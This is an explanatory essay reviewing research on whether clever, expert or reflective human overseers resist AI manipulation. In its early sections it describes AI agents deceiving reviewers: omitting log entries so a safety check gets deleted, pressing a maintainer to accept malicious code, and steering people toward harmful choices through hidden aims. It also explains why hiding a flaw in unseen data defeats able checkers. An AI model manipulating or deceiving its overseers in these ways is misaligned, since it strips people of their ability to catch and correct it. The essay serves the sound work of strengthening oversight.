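# Are cognitively sophisticated overseers harder or easier for an AI to manipulate?

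## What would it mean for an overseer to be manipulated, and what counts as sophistication?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can check what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals and software companies rely on it, and some laws require it. Its weakness is that much of the overseers' information now comes from the system they are checking, which can write a misleading explanation as fluently as an honest one. Clever, knowledgeable or well-trained people might cope with this better than others, but there are also reasons to suspect that some of these qualities make a person easier to mislead. Almost nobody has tested this on working AI overseers, so most of the evidence comes from people doing other tasks, such as judging news headlines, reading scans or sorting email.

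### Who overseers are

An overseer is a person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop an AI system's work. Examples include a software engineer who reads an AI agent's code and the agent's own summary of it before deciding whether the code goes into the product, an evaluator at an AI company who judges whether a model's explanation of something it did is sound, and a clinician who signs off an AI's suggested diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical case in which software marks suspected bleeding on head scans, doctors read the scans with those marks visible, and a senior radiologist audits the results. The paper defines an overseer as someone who monitors and intervenes, and oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe.

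Under *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without adequate checking.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play around running AI systems, doesn't count someone as an overseer if they click "approve" on every decision without real judgment, even if they hold the job title. It also requires an overseer to stand outside the normal chain of decisions and be able to intervene without taking part in each one, which would rule out a clinician who must sign every report. Gaube and colleagues do count a radiologist who corrects a single AI-written report. Their broader usage suits a discussion of manipulation better,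 since a misleading explanation can work on people both inside and outside the chain of decisions.

### Manipulation, honest persuasion and plain error

Manipulation is influence that works by misleading a person or bypassing their judgment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the listener's scrutiny. The study treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. Coercion, which takes options away, and nudging, which changes how options are presented, are distinct from manipulation.

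Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a safety check from a program and tells the reviewer that the check has never been triggered. If that is true and the agent attaches the full log, a reviewer who agrees has responded to an honest argument, even if she opposed the change at first. If the agent left out the part of the log where the check was triggered to get the change approved, it has manipulated her. If the agent misread the log, it has made an error. In the last two cases, the same bad code may go into the product, and the reviewer may be unable to tell the cases apart.

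The difference seems to lie in the agent's intent, but there is no agreed way to establish what an AI system intends. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. The paper counts a system as having intent if its behaviour makes sense as reasoning or planning towards some objective, and makes no claim about an inner life. It also notes that a system can learn to manipulate without its designers wanting it to. Language models train on human writing that contains plenty of manipulation, and systems that developers tune on human approval can earn that approval by gaming it. The second route matters for oversight because approval is what an overseer gives.

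Carroll and colleagues argue that covertness best separates manipulation from persuasion, because people generally know when they are being persuaded. This needs a small adjustment for overseers, who may know that an AI is trying to influence them without knowing how. A code reviewer, for example, knows that the agent is arguing for its own code in its summary, but she may not know what it left out. Covertness is also hard to measure, because people can be wrong about what influenced them, and asking them whether a system swayed them may prompt them to say yes.

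An attempt at manipulation can also fail. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which occurs whenever a system tries to subvert someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the person's beliefs or actions change for the worse. Across nine experiments with 10,101 people, they found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it changed minds. Counting these cues in a transcript is therefore a poor way to judge whether an overseer is safe, and evaluators have to examine the overseer's decisions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test by the institute in which an AI agent tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides what code the project accepts, to approve malicious code, and the maintainer refused.

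Far more studies deal with ordinary AI error than with manipulation. Typically, researchers give people advice from a system that sometimes makes unintentional mistakes and see who follows the advice. These studies are still useful because most manipulation requires the target to accept something false at some point, and a doctor who cannot catch an accidental mistake is unlikely to catch a deliberate one. The studies also show how much weight people give to an AI's advice before any attempt to persuade them.

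Studies of wrong answers fall short as tests of manipulation because ordinary errors aren't targeted at the overseer. A manipulative system can mislead where the overseer is weak and be accurate everywhere else, so its good track record can earn trust it doesn't deserve. It can also tailor its explanation to doubts the overseer has just raised, or mislead using only true statements, which these studies hardly cover.

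One trial allows a rough comparison between manipulation and ordinary error. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical choices with an AI agent. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Some people got a neutral agent that tried to help them, and others got an agent with the hidden aim of steering them toward a harmful option. On emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the neutral agent and in 42.3% after talking to the manipulative one. On financial choices, the figure was about 60% for the manipulative agent and either 28.3% or 35.8% for the neutral one (the paper's results section and abstract disagree). The neutral agent's figures roughly reflect ordinary error by the person or the AI, and the hidden aim accounts for the increase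 with the manipulative agent. At least three-quarters of the people in every manipulated group still called the agent helpful.

So resistance to random error probably overstates resistance to manipulation, though not always, because what a manipulator says can give it away. In the same trial, a third group faced an agent equipped with established psychological tactics. On financial choices, 28.9% of that group mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with none of those who dealt with the neutral agent. The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, not professionals whose job requires suspicion.

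### Four kinds of sophistication

"Sophisticated" can refer to at least four qualities, and an overseer can have plenty of one and little of another.

| Kind | What it is | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | General skill at reasoning | Tests of intelligence or numeracy |
| Expertise | Knowledge of the subject at hand, and practice in it | Qualifications, years in the job, tests of subject knowledge |
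| Thinking disposition | *Need for cognition*: enjoying effortful thought and engaging in it | Questionnaire |
| | *Cognitive reflection*: checking a tempting first answer before giving it | Short trick problems |
| Training | Instruction in reasoning, in common biases or in spotting manipulation | Comparing people who took a course with people who did not |

In the best-known trick problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer that comes to mind first is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Solving the problem takes a little arithmetic as well as a pause to question the first answer, so cognitive reflection scores partly measure ability.

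Treating these qualities as one would hide real differences. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) pooled 256,337 judgments of true and false news headlines, made by 11,561 people in 31 American experiments. People who scored high on cognitive reflection were much better at telling true headlines from false (an estimated effect of 0.66). Formal education had no credible effect on that skill (0.07), and more educated people were slightly more likely to call any headline true. On this evidence, a degree is a bad proxy for careful thinking. But participants were judging fixed headlines, not arguing with someone who could reply, and having a degree doesn't mean having expertise in a headline's subject.

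Even the two thinking dispositions, cognitive reflection and need for cognition, can differ in how well they predict resistance to false information. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that AI advisers could be very persuasive even when wrong, and that people high in need for cognition resisted them best. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* reviews earlier work on false news, in which cognitive reflection is reliably associated with better judgment, but need for cognition has limited or inconsistent links once researchers account for general ability. Perhaps enjoying thinking helps people in a live conversation but does little when they judge a headline, or perhaps the need for cognition questionnaire partly measures intelligence.

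### Two opposed intuitions

The ordinary view is that sharper people are harder to fool, because bad arguments have gaps that people who reason well or know the subject should find. This fits a psychological theory that people believe false things mainly because they accept a quick intuitive answer without examining it. If that is right, anything that gets overseers to stop and think will make them harder to manipulate, and it will also help to choose overseers who already do so.

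The opposite view has been popular among writers on rationality, and it comes in two versions that are easy to confuse. In the first, found in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* (2007), people mislead themselves. Yudkowsky recalls telling his mother that experts are overconfident, then realising that he had given her a reason to dismiss any expert she disliked. Drawing on experiments by the political scientists Taber and Lodge, he suggests that knowledge and skill can make people better at motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion they want. For example, a skilled code reviewer facing a deadline can find convincing reasons why a worrying line of code is fine.

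In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (a 2019 repost), Scott Alexander argues that a good enough arguer can lead people almost anywhere if they can follow a long, subtle argument and feel bound to accept its conclusion when they find no flaw. This doesn't work on people who shrug and carry on as before. Alexander thinks taking ideas seriously is the wrong strategy for nearly everyone, nearly all the time. The cleverest people he knows are the best at it, and he suspects this is because only they can do it without immediate disaster.

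The two versions call for different evidence. Excuse-making would happen even with a passive AI, as long as the overseer already leans towards approval. An overseer with no stake in the outcome could still be argued into a mistake, but only by an AI that argues. Neither version strictly contradicts the ordinary view, because a person could be better than average at spotting false claims in general and worse than average on the few they badly want to be true.

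### Hard to move is not the same as hard to fool

Alexander's shrug does protect an overseer from bad arguments, but it also makes her dismiss good ones. If she rejects everything, a misleading explanation will never lead her to approve a harmful action. She will also block all the useful work, and her employer will soon bypass her.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, pulls the two qualities apart. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, apply it to true and false headlines. Their measure of discernment, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

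d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person accepts true and false claims equally often, and higher is better.

Suppose overseer A accepts 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while overseer B accepts 60% of true claims and 15% of false ones.

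A: d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.40) = 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.9

B: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.15) = 0.25 + 1.04 ≈ 1.3

B is worse than A at telling true claims from false ones, but B accepts false claims much less often because B is more cautious. Counting only successful deceptions would therefore make B look like the safer overseer. Signal detection theory measures caution separately from discernment, as response bias, c, which is the average of the same two z-scores with the sign reversed. A positive c means a tendency to reject claims. B's c is about +0.4 and A's is about −0.7.

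Whether the difference matters depends on the work. Out of 1,000 claims of which 10 are false, A would accept four of the false ones and wrongly reject about 50 true ones. B would accept one or two false ones and wrongly reject about 396 true ones. If a single false claim could be catastrophic, B may still be preferable. But caution is easier to change than discernment. Making B more or less strict would reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. If A became strict enough to accept only 15% of false claims, as B does, then with the same d′ of 1.9 it would still accept about 81% of the true ones, compared with B's 60%.

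A suspicious temperament also doesn't guarantee even B's modest advantage. Puebla and colleagues showed 32 headlines about COVID-19 to 634 people at Chilean universities, nearly all of them students, and measured their "naïve scepticism", a habit of rejecting information simply to be sceptical. People with more of it accepted more of the false headlines and had lower d′, apparently because they distrusted little besides official sources.

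Researchers often assess how people respond to AI advice with two measures that start from what the person thought beforehand. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the possible outcomes. Someone who was right can keep their view or give it up after receiving wrong advice, and someone who was wrong can accept or reject correct advice.

- **Resistance to incorrect advice** is the share of cases in which a person who was right stays right after wrong advice.
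- **Uptake of correct advice** is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches after right advice.

Say a radiologist reads 200 scans before seeing the AI's opinion. On 20 of them she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 14, so her resistance is 70%. On 30 she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches on 24, so her uptake is 80%. Either number alone is close to meaningless, because a colleague who never switched would score 100% on resistance and 0% on uptake, and one who always switched to the AI's answer would score the reverse.

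*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how seemingly helpful information can lead people to accept more good advice but reject less bad advice. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined a car's photographs with its specifications. Some could also see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, these people followed the advice more often, whether it was good or bad, as if agreement made it more reliable. But the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right 75% of the time whether or not its sources agreed, and people who saw the separate conclusions got no better at telling good advice from bad.

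Both advice measures require the answer an overseer gave before seeing the advice, and many overseers never have one. An engineer reviewing an agent's code, for example, usually sees the problem and the agent's solution together. For her, d′ is the more natural measure, provided somebody knows which of the changes she approved were sound.

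## Are more intelligent people harder to persuade?

Intelligence can both protect people from persuasion and expose them to it, as the American psychologist William McGuire showed with a model he published in 1968. Before a message can persuade someone, they have to take it in, which means paying attention to it and understanding it. Then they have to yield, which means accepting what they have understood. The chance of persuasion is the product of the two:

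P(persuaded) = P(reception) × P(yielding)

More intelligent people take in more of a difficult message, which makes them easier to persuade, but they are also quicker to find fault with it and surer of their own opinions, which makes them harder to persuade.

### How the message changes who is at risk

The table works through the model with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is reception and the second is yielding.

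| Ability | Ordinary message | Very clear message | Very strong argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| Middle | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |

An ordinary message is most likely to persuade people of middling ability, so a graph of persuasion against ability is an upside-down U. Going from low to middle ability multiplies reception by 2.5 and cuts yielding by a third, so persuasion rises. Going from middle to high ability multiplies reception by 1.8 but cuts yielding by two-thirds, so persuasion falls.

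If the persuader explains the argument so clearly that 90% of people at every ability level understand it, high-ability people are the least likely to be persuaded. They are no safer than before, but the other groups are now easier to persuade because more of them understand the argument. If instead the argument is so good that 60% of those who understand it accept it, whatever their ability, high-ability people are the most likely to be persuaded, because they are the most likely to understand it.

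An AI persuader could create either situation. Language models can rephrase an argument as often as a reader asks and pitch it at the reader's level, so the very clear message is the natural first guess. The other case requires an argument in which more able readers find no more fault than anyone else. Such an argument is hard to write for a false conclusion if the reader can check every step, but much easier if the falsehood rests on something the reader never sees. If an AI agent leaves inconvenient entries out of a log, a reviewer can examine the remaining argument closely and still find it valid. Her intelligence helps only if it prompts her to ask for the whole log. If an AI explained itself clearly and also hid the flaw this way, reception would be 0.9 and yielding 0.6 at every level of ability, so it would persuade 54% of people at each level.

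McGuire's formula counts all persuasion, including persuasion by a sound argument. A group that yields 20% of the time may be discerning or merely stubborn, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two. It also rules out persuasion by a message people don't understand. Chaiken (1980) drew attention to the simple rules people use instead of weighing arguments. An overseer who thinks "this model is usually right" can approve a change without understanding the explanation, so the table probably understates how often low-ability people are persuaded.

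### Persuasion experiments and leading questions

Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood tested McGuire's prediction in 1992 by pooling earlier experiments on social influence. They found that people of lower intelligence were easier to influence than those of higher intelligence. The upside-down U appeared for self-esteem instead, as people of moderate self-esteem were easier to influence than those at either end. For intelligence, the fall in yielding seems to have outweighed the rise in reception, perhaps because experimenters tend to write messages that everyone can follow. But comparing lower scorers with higher ones can miss a peak between them, as it would in the table's ordinary case, where both ends are at 0.18 and the middle is much higher.

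Research on police interviews is closer to what happens when an AI pushes back against an overseer's objection. Interrogative suggestibility is the extent to which people accept what a questioner implies during formal questioning and answer accordingly. The standard test is the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* (Biondi, Mazza and colleagues, 2020) used it to test 172 people in Italy aged 55 and over. An interviewer read each person a 180-word story and, 50 minutes later, asked 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The interviewer then told them they had done badly and asked all the questions again. The test counts how many misleading questions people go along with at first and how many answers they change after the criticism.

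Biondi and colleagues found that lower non-verbal intelligence and poorer memory were each associated with greater suggestibility, more strongly in people over 65 than in those aged 55 to 64. They also cite two earlier studies in which people with lower IQs were more suggestible.

Giving way to please someone may have little to do with intelligence, though. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* reports on 454 children aged 10 to 15 who took an IQ test, the suggestibility test and a questionnaire on compliance, meaning how readily they go along with other people. Compliance had a correlation of −0.03 with IQ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, and of 0.50 with going along with the first round of misleading questions. Children questioned by an adult are very different from professionals dealing with software, but the result is a reason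 not to assume that an intelligent reviewer will resist a persistent agent.

Eyewitness experiments test whether a false account can replace people's memory of what they saw. Participants watch an event, usually on video or slides, are then given an account of it that contains false details, and take a memory test. In *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*, Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene (2024) collected nine studies of adults that compared results on this test with scores for reasoning, perception or memory. In 21 of the studies' 23 comparisons, people with higher ability scores were less misled.

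That tally is weaker evidence than it looks. Eleven of the 23 comparisons come from a single study of 436 Chinese students. One experiment counts as a success even though working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, protected only participants who believed they had taken a drug that boosts thinking (a correlation of −0.28, against 0.06 for the rest). Both failures involved verbal intelligence or verbal reasoning, which matters here because an overseer mostly deals with an AI's written explanations. However, three other verbal measures did show protection.

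The correlations are modest. Among the studies that Brassil and colleagues review, one found a correlation of −0.20 between spatial reasoning and being misled, and another, with only 38 people, found −0.35 for working memory. If scores are normally distributed, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher ability score would be the less misled about 56% of the time at a correlation of −0.20 and 61% of the time at −0.35, compared with 50% if there were no correlation. Even people with extraordinary memories for their own lives can be misled.

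### False headlines and misleading science news

The meta-analysis of news headlines by Sultan and colleagues gives a better idea of how large the protection is, because it separates discernment from caution. People two standard deviations apart in cognitive reflection differed by an estimated 0.66 in d′, the measure of discernment. Someone who outscores 84% of people on the trick problems is roughly two standard deviations above someone who outscores 16%.

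The paper's model and estimates imply that, for a typical headline, the higher scorer would accept about 74% of true headlines and 19% of false ones, while the lower scorer would accept about 69% and 36%. The more reflective person accepts about half as many false headlines without rejecting more true ones, mainly because they are better at telling true headlines from false ones, and partly because they are slightly more cautious.

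The near-zero figure for education, 0.07, measures what schooling adds among people who are equally reflective, because the model estimated the effects of all the factors together. If education makes people more reflective, that benefit would be counted under reflection rather than education.

Whether people saw a headline's source and where they were recruited mattered about as much as how reflective they were. Discernment was 0.44 higher in studies that showed the source, which is two-thirds of the effect of cognitive reflection. This compares different studies, and the plausible range is wide (0.15 to 0.74), but telling people where a claim comes from may help nearly as much as finding more reflective people. Discernment also differed by 0.60 between two websites that researchers use to recruit participants, so results depend heavily on who signs up.

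All these participants were American. *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia*, a research review, found no demographic group that was consistently susceptible. Analytical thinking and education mattered, but who was susceptible varied with the claim and the setting.

True statements in science news can mislead readers. For example, a report that heavy television viewers get dementia more often may be accurate, yet it leaves many readers believing that television causes dementia. In *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025) gave University of Oklahoma students real news excerpts of this kind and asked whether, according to the article, one thing caused the other. The students also took tests of numeracy and scientific reasoning (the ability to judge the quality of evidence).

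Among the 200 students in the first study, numeracy had almost no direct relationship with making the mistake (a correlation of −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero). Students with better scientific reasoning tended to make it less often (−0.28). The second study, of 342 students, measured overconfidence by comparing how sure students were of their answer with whether it was right. Overconfidence had a correlation of −0.12 with numeracy and −0.28 with scientific reasoning.

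Perrin and colleagues explain the results as a chain in which numerate people reason better about science and people who reason better about science are less often misled. Multiplying the links gives numeracy's contribution:

first study: 0.22 × −0.28 ≈ −0.06

second study: 0.28 × −0.28 ≈ −0.08

These effects are very small, and tests taken in one sitting can't show that numeracy comes first in the chain. Two-thirds of the students in the first study also failed an attention check. More numerate students were no less inclined overall to act on the misreading, for example by cutting down on television or urging their families to (correlations of 0.02 and 0.05). The paper's title therefore somewhat overstates the role of numeracy. Its data better support a role for the specific skill of judging evidence.

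### Old age and the educated fraud victim

People often cite fraud as proof that intelligence is no defence against persuasion. The research mixes a claim about failing memory with one about educated investors, and the two should be considered separately.

The evidence on memory fairly consistently shows that older people are more suggestible. In the Italian study, age was the best predictor of suggestibility, ahead of intelligence and memory. Dementia alone did not explain this, because the researchers had excluded people who scored below the cut-off on a screening test for cognitive impairment. Brassil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people over 65 were moderately more prone than younger adults to absorb false details about an event. Biondi and colleagues connect this kind of vulnerability with older people's high risk of being defrauded.

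Yet older people did better than younger ones in the headline studies (an effect of 0.38 on d′) and were more cautious. Decades of knowledge about how the world works help people judge a headline, while resisting a leading question depends on remembering what happened. Older people who join online studies may also be unusually sharp. Either way, declining memory seems to be a greater danger than age itself. A younger overseer can be similarly vulnerable if she has to follow a long exchange with an AI while doing something else, since divided attention during an event also makes people more likely to absorb false details about it afterwards.

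The claim about educated investors comes from surveys of victims. According to a summary of earlier surveys by AARP (2017), an American organisation for older people, investment fraud victims are usually older men with more education, higher incomes and good financial knowledge. Taken at face value, this suggests that financial knowledge makes people easier to cheat.

But people can lose money to a fraudulent investment pitch only if they hear it and have savings to invest. The chance of becoming a victim is the chance of getting a pitch times the chance of falling for it, which has the same form as McGuire's formula. For example, if 600 out of 1,000 financially literate people get a fraudulent pitch and 5% of those fall for it, there are 30 victims. If 100 out of 1,000 less literate people get one and 15% of those fall for it, there are 15 victims. Two-thirds of all the victims are then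 financially literate, even though a literate person who gets a pitch is only a third as likely to fall for it.

The actual numbers are unknown, but there is good evidence that exposure differs. An AARP survey compared more than 200 known victims of investment fraud with 800 ordinary investors, which at least removes the difference between people who invest and people who don't. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Are some people more susceptible to investment fraud than others?* (2017), the victims more often received targeted calls and emails from brokers, made five or more investment decisions a year and were open to unsolicited pitches. More of them also said they saw building wealth as a measure of success in life, so they may have wanted the offers to be true.

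*Retail Investors and Investment Fraud Victims* found that financially literate investors in a national American sample shared several characteristics with fraud victims. For example, they traded more often than overconfident investors and kept more of their money in stocks. These habits create opportunities to be cheated, but the study didn't show that literate investors were worse at spotting fraud.

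Exposure matters for other frauds too. InvestmentNews' *Loneliness, risk-taking makes older Americans prime fraud targets, Finra says* (2025) reports that, among 905 known victims surveyed about several kinds of fraud, those who answered calls from unknown numbers or entered sweepstakes had been defrauded more often.

A fairer test compares people who have all encountered a scam. *Exposed to Scams*, a report from the investor-education foundation of the American brokerage regulator FINRA, compares victims with non-victims. According to Financial Advisor, people who had lower financial literacy or were socially isolated were more likely to lose money. The literacy finding fits the view that knowledge helps people resist a scam once they encounter it. But the report covers many kinds of scam, so it doesn't settle the matter for investment fraud, where a pitch may be aimed at people who know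 investment vocabulary.

People who get cheated probably do tend to be educated, but that seems to be weak evidence that education makes people gullible. Knowledge could still raise someone's overall risk by giving them the confidence to trade more and take more calls.

An overseer's employer largely decides how many manipulation attempts the overseer faces. If a company sends its hardest and most contested cases to its ablest reviewers, those reviewers may account for most of the successful deceptions even though they are the best at resisting each attempt. Judging them by the number of times an AI has fooled them, rather than by the share of attempts that succeed, would repeat the mistake of the victim surveys.

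### How much protection, and for whom

In these studies, more able people are usually harder to mislead, but the size of the advantage varies a lot. Cognitive reflection roughly halves acceptance of false headlines across a wide range of people. The correlations in the eyewitness studies are modest, and general numeracy barely helps with misleading science news.

The range of ability in these studies limits what we can conclude from them about overseers. Most of the eyewitness studies used only university students, as did both studies of science news. Students are probably abler than average, but few if any of these participants were senior engineers, specialist doctors or AI evaluators, who have been through many more rounds of selection. The Italian volunteers were even less like these professionals, averaging about 11 years of schooling in the youngest group and seven in the oldest.

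Even if the benefit continues in a straight line to the top of the range, it will be harder to see and to use among people an employer has already selected. When a group's scores are less spread out than the population's, a correlation shrinks according to

r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

where r is the size of the correlation in the population and u is the group's spread as a fraction of the population's. Take a correlation of 0.30 and a team whose ability scores are half as spread out as everyone's. The correlation within the team is then about 0.16. The abler of two randomly chosen colleagues would be the harder one to mislead about 55% of the time, compared with 60% for two members of the public. Short tests make the problem worse, because a set of trick problems can't rank people who all get full marks.

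The relationship between intelligence and persuadability may also stop being linear when the material is harder. Almost anyone can understand a headline or a short story, so these studies mostly test yielding, and reception varies little. Overseers read material that most people couldn't follow at all, such as a long technical case for changing a piece of software. Even among very able people, some will follow the whole argument and others won't, and those who follow it may be the ones it persuades.

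## Does reasoning skill make people better at deceiving themselves?

Yudkowsky worried that clever people are better at motivated reasoning, or arguing themselves towards a conclusion they want. The claim that abler or better informed people do more of this is called the sophistication effect. If the effect is real, an employer who picks the sharpest reviewers may be picking the people best at finding reasons to approve what they already hope is fine. The evidence for it comes mostly from experiments about American politics. Larger, later experiments have mostly failed to confirm it, though one of the best did find that people of every ability read evidence somewhat more accurately when it supports their side.

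### Knowledge as ammunition

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, attributed the sophistication effect to both motive and ability. Everyone who reasons about politics wants to be right, but most people also want to defend their side, and strong feelings motivate them to do so. Well-informed people are better able to do it because they can recall more facts to use against an unwelcome argument. In this account, people try to be fair but don't notice how much their existing feelings bias their conclusions.

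They ran two experiments, with 126 and 136 students from introductory politics courses at Stony Brook University. In one task, students could open eight of 16 arguments about gun control or affirmative action, and before opening an argument they saw only which organisation it came from. In another, they rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side, from 0 to 100. The researchers told the students to set their feelings aside and to expect to explain the controversy to other students.

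The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also put more effort into looking for flaws in opposing arguments and, when free to choose, sought out sources that agreed with them. Their attitudes grew more extreme after they read both sides. These tendencies were clearest in students with strong views and in those who did best on a 17-question quiz about political facts, such as what proportion of Congress must vote to override a presidential veto.

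A quiz like that measures something closer to expertise than to reasoning skill. Arguments about affirmative action also have no correct strength score. A student who knows a good reply to an argument has a sound reason to rate it low, so some of the difference between well-informed and poorly informed students may not have been bias. The danger Yudkowsky had in mind was learning about biases, and nobody in these experiments was doing that.

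### A table with a right answer

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) avoided both difficulties by testing numeracy and using a problem with a correct answer. Surveys had already found that the Americans who understood science best disagreed most about climate change and nuclear power. Numerate people should disagree less if public disagreement comes from not understanding the evidence, but they might disagree more if people use their understanding to protect their standing in a group.

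The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,111 American adults, and each of them saw the results of one invented study. For some it was a trial of a new skin cream. For others it compared cities that had banned people from carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't. The gun version looked like this:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 |

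The question was whether cities with the ban were more likely to see crime rise or fall than cities without it. Most people who meet a table like this take one of two shortcuts. Some look only at the top row, see that 223 is much bigger than 75, and conclude that the ban made crime worse. Others compare 223 with the 107 below it and reach the same conclusion. But there are more than twice as many cities in the top row, so the fair comparison is between shares:

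with the ban: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 75%

without the ban: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 84%

Crime rose less often where there was a ban, so these results favour gun control, and both shortcuts give the wrong answer.

For half the people, the researchers swapped the column headings but kept the numbers the same. In this version, crime fell in 75% of the cities with the ban and 84% of those without it, so the correct answer was that the ban did harm, although the shortcuts suggested that it worked. The skin cream table used the same four numbers and the same swap, but counted patients whose rash got better or worse instead of cities. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the four versions so that they could compare how liberals and conservatives read identical numbers.

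59% of people got the problem wrong. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whichever way the headings were arranged, and about 75% of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. In the gun versions, only 57% of that tenth did. More numerate people no longer did better when the correct answer was politically unwelcome. The table below gives the estimated advantage of a person who got seven of the nine numeracy questions right over one who got three.

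| | Correct answer suits their politics | Correct answer goes against their politics |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | +32 points | +11 points |
| Conservative Republicans | +21 points | +3 points |

On average, highly numerate people were about 27 percentage points more likely than less numerate people to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, and about 7 points more likely when it contradicted their politics. The most numerate were therefore the most polarised, with a gap of 45 points between those whose politics suited the correct answer and those whose politics it contradicted, compared with 25 points among the less numerate.

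Kahan and colleagues argue that this is rational for the individual. One citizen's opinion about gun control has no effect on crime, but a citizen who disagrees with their group can lose friends, standing and even work. People who reason well have as much to gain as anyone else from agreeing with their group, and they can use their skill to do so.

The evidence for this finding was weaker than its fame suggested. The 20-point widening has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so it could have been as small as 4 points. The top tenth of the sample was only about 110 people, or roughly 14 for each combination of version and political side. The estimates for very numerate people therefore depended heavily on a statistical model fitted to the whole sample.

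### What happened when others tried it

The first challenge to Kahan's result led to an argument about what counts as a replication. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found that people in general favoured welcome answers, but that numerate people did so no more than others. They reported this as a failure to replicate Kahan's result. Kahan objected by email, and *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018) prints the exchange. Ballarini agreed that "replication" was the wrong word. Sloman conceded that the study would have been better with more people and more conservatives, but he stood by the report, pointing out that each participant had solved several problems and that the results went in the opposite direction to the prediction.

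Kahan had the stronger argument. In *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's own website, Brandt (2017) put the sample at 66 students, 1% of them conservative. Giving each student more problems helps measure differences between problems, but with so few people to compare, it does little to show how numerate people differ from less numerate ones, or liberals from conservatives.

Kahan and Peters then argued that a proper test needs a large sample resembling the American public, and ran one themselves. According to *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020), the test had 1,596 participants and reproduced the original finding. A replication by the original team is useful, but less convincing than one by researchers with no stake in the result.

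Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to answer the objection about sampling in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members are chosen at random from American households instead of volunteering, and checked beforehand with one of the original authors that it was representative enough. They had 2,355 participants, about twice as many as Kahan. Each person saw Kahan's numbers attached to one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. They also preregistered the study, publishing their plan before they knew the results.

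People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more accurate, and numeracy helped them about as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome, which is evidence against the sophistication effect. The estimated benefit of numeracy was 0.111 for welcome answers and 0.110 for unwelcome ones. The interaction, which measures the difference between the two benefits, was 0.002, effectively zero.

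On gun control, the original topic, the results leaned the opposite way from Kahan's. People in the lower half for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited them, while the difference for the upper half was 2 points and could easily have been chance. The contrast between the halves was too uncertain to show that numeracy reduces bias. Taxation was the only one of the five issues on which the results resembled Kahan's, and that pattern could also have been chance.

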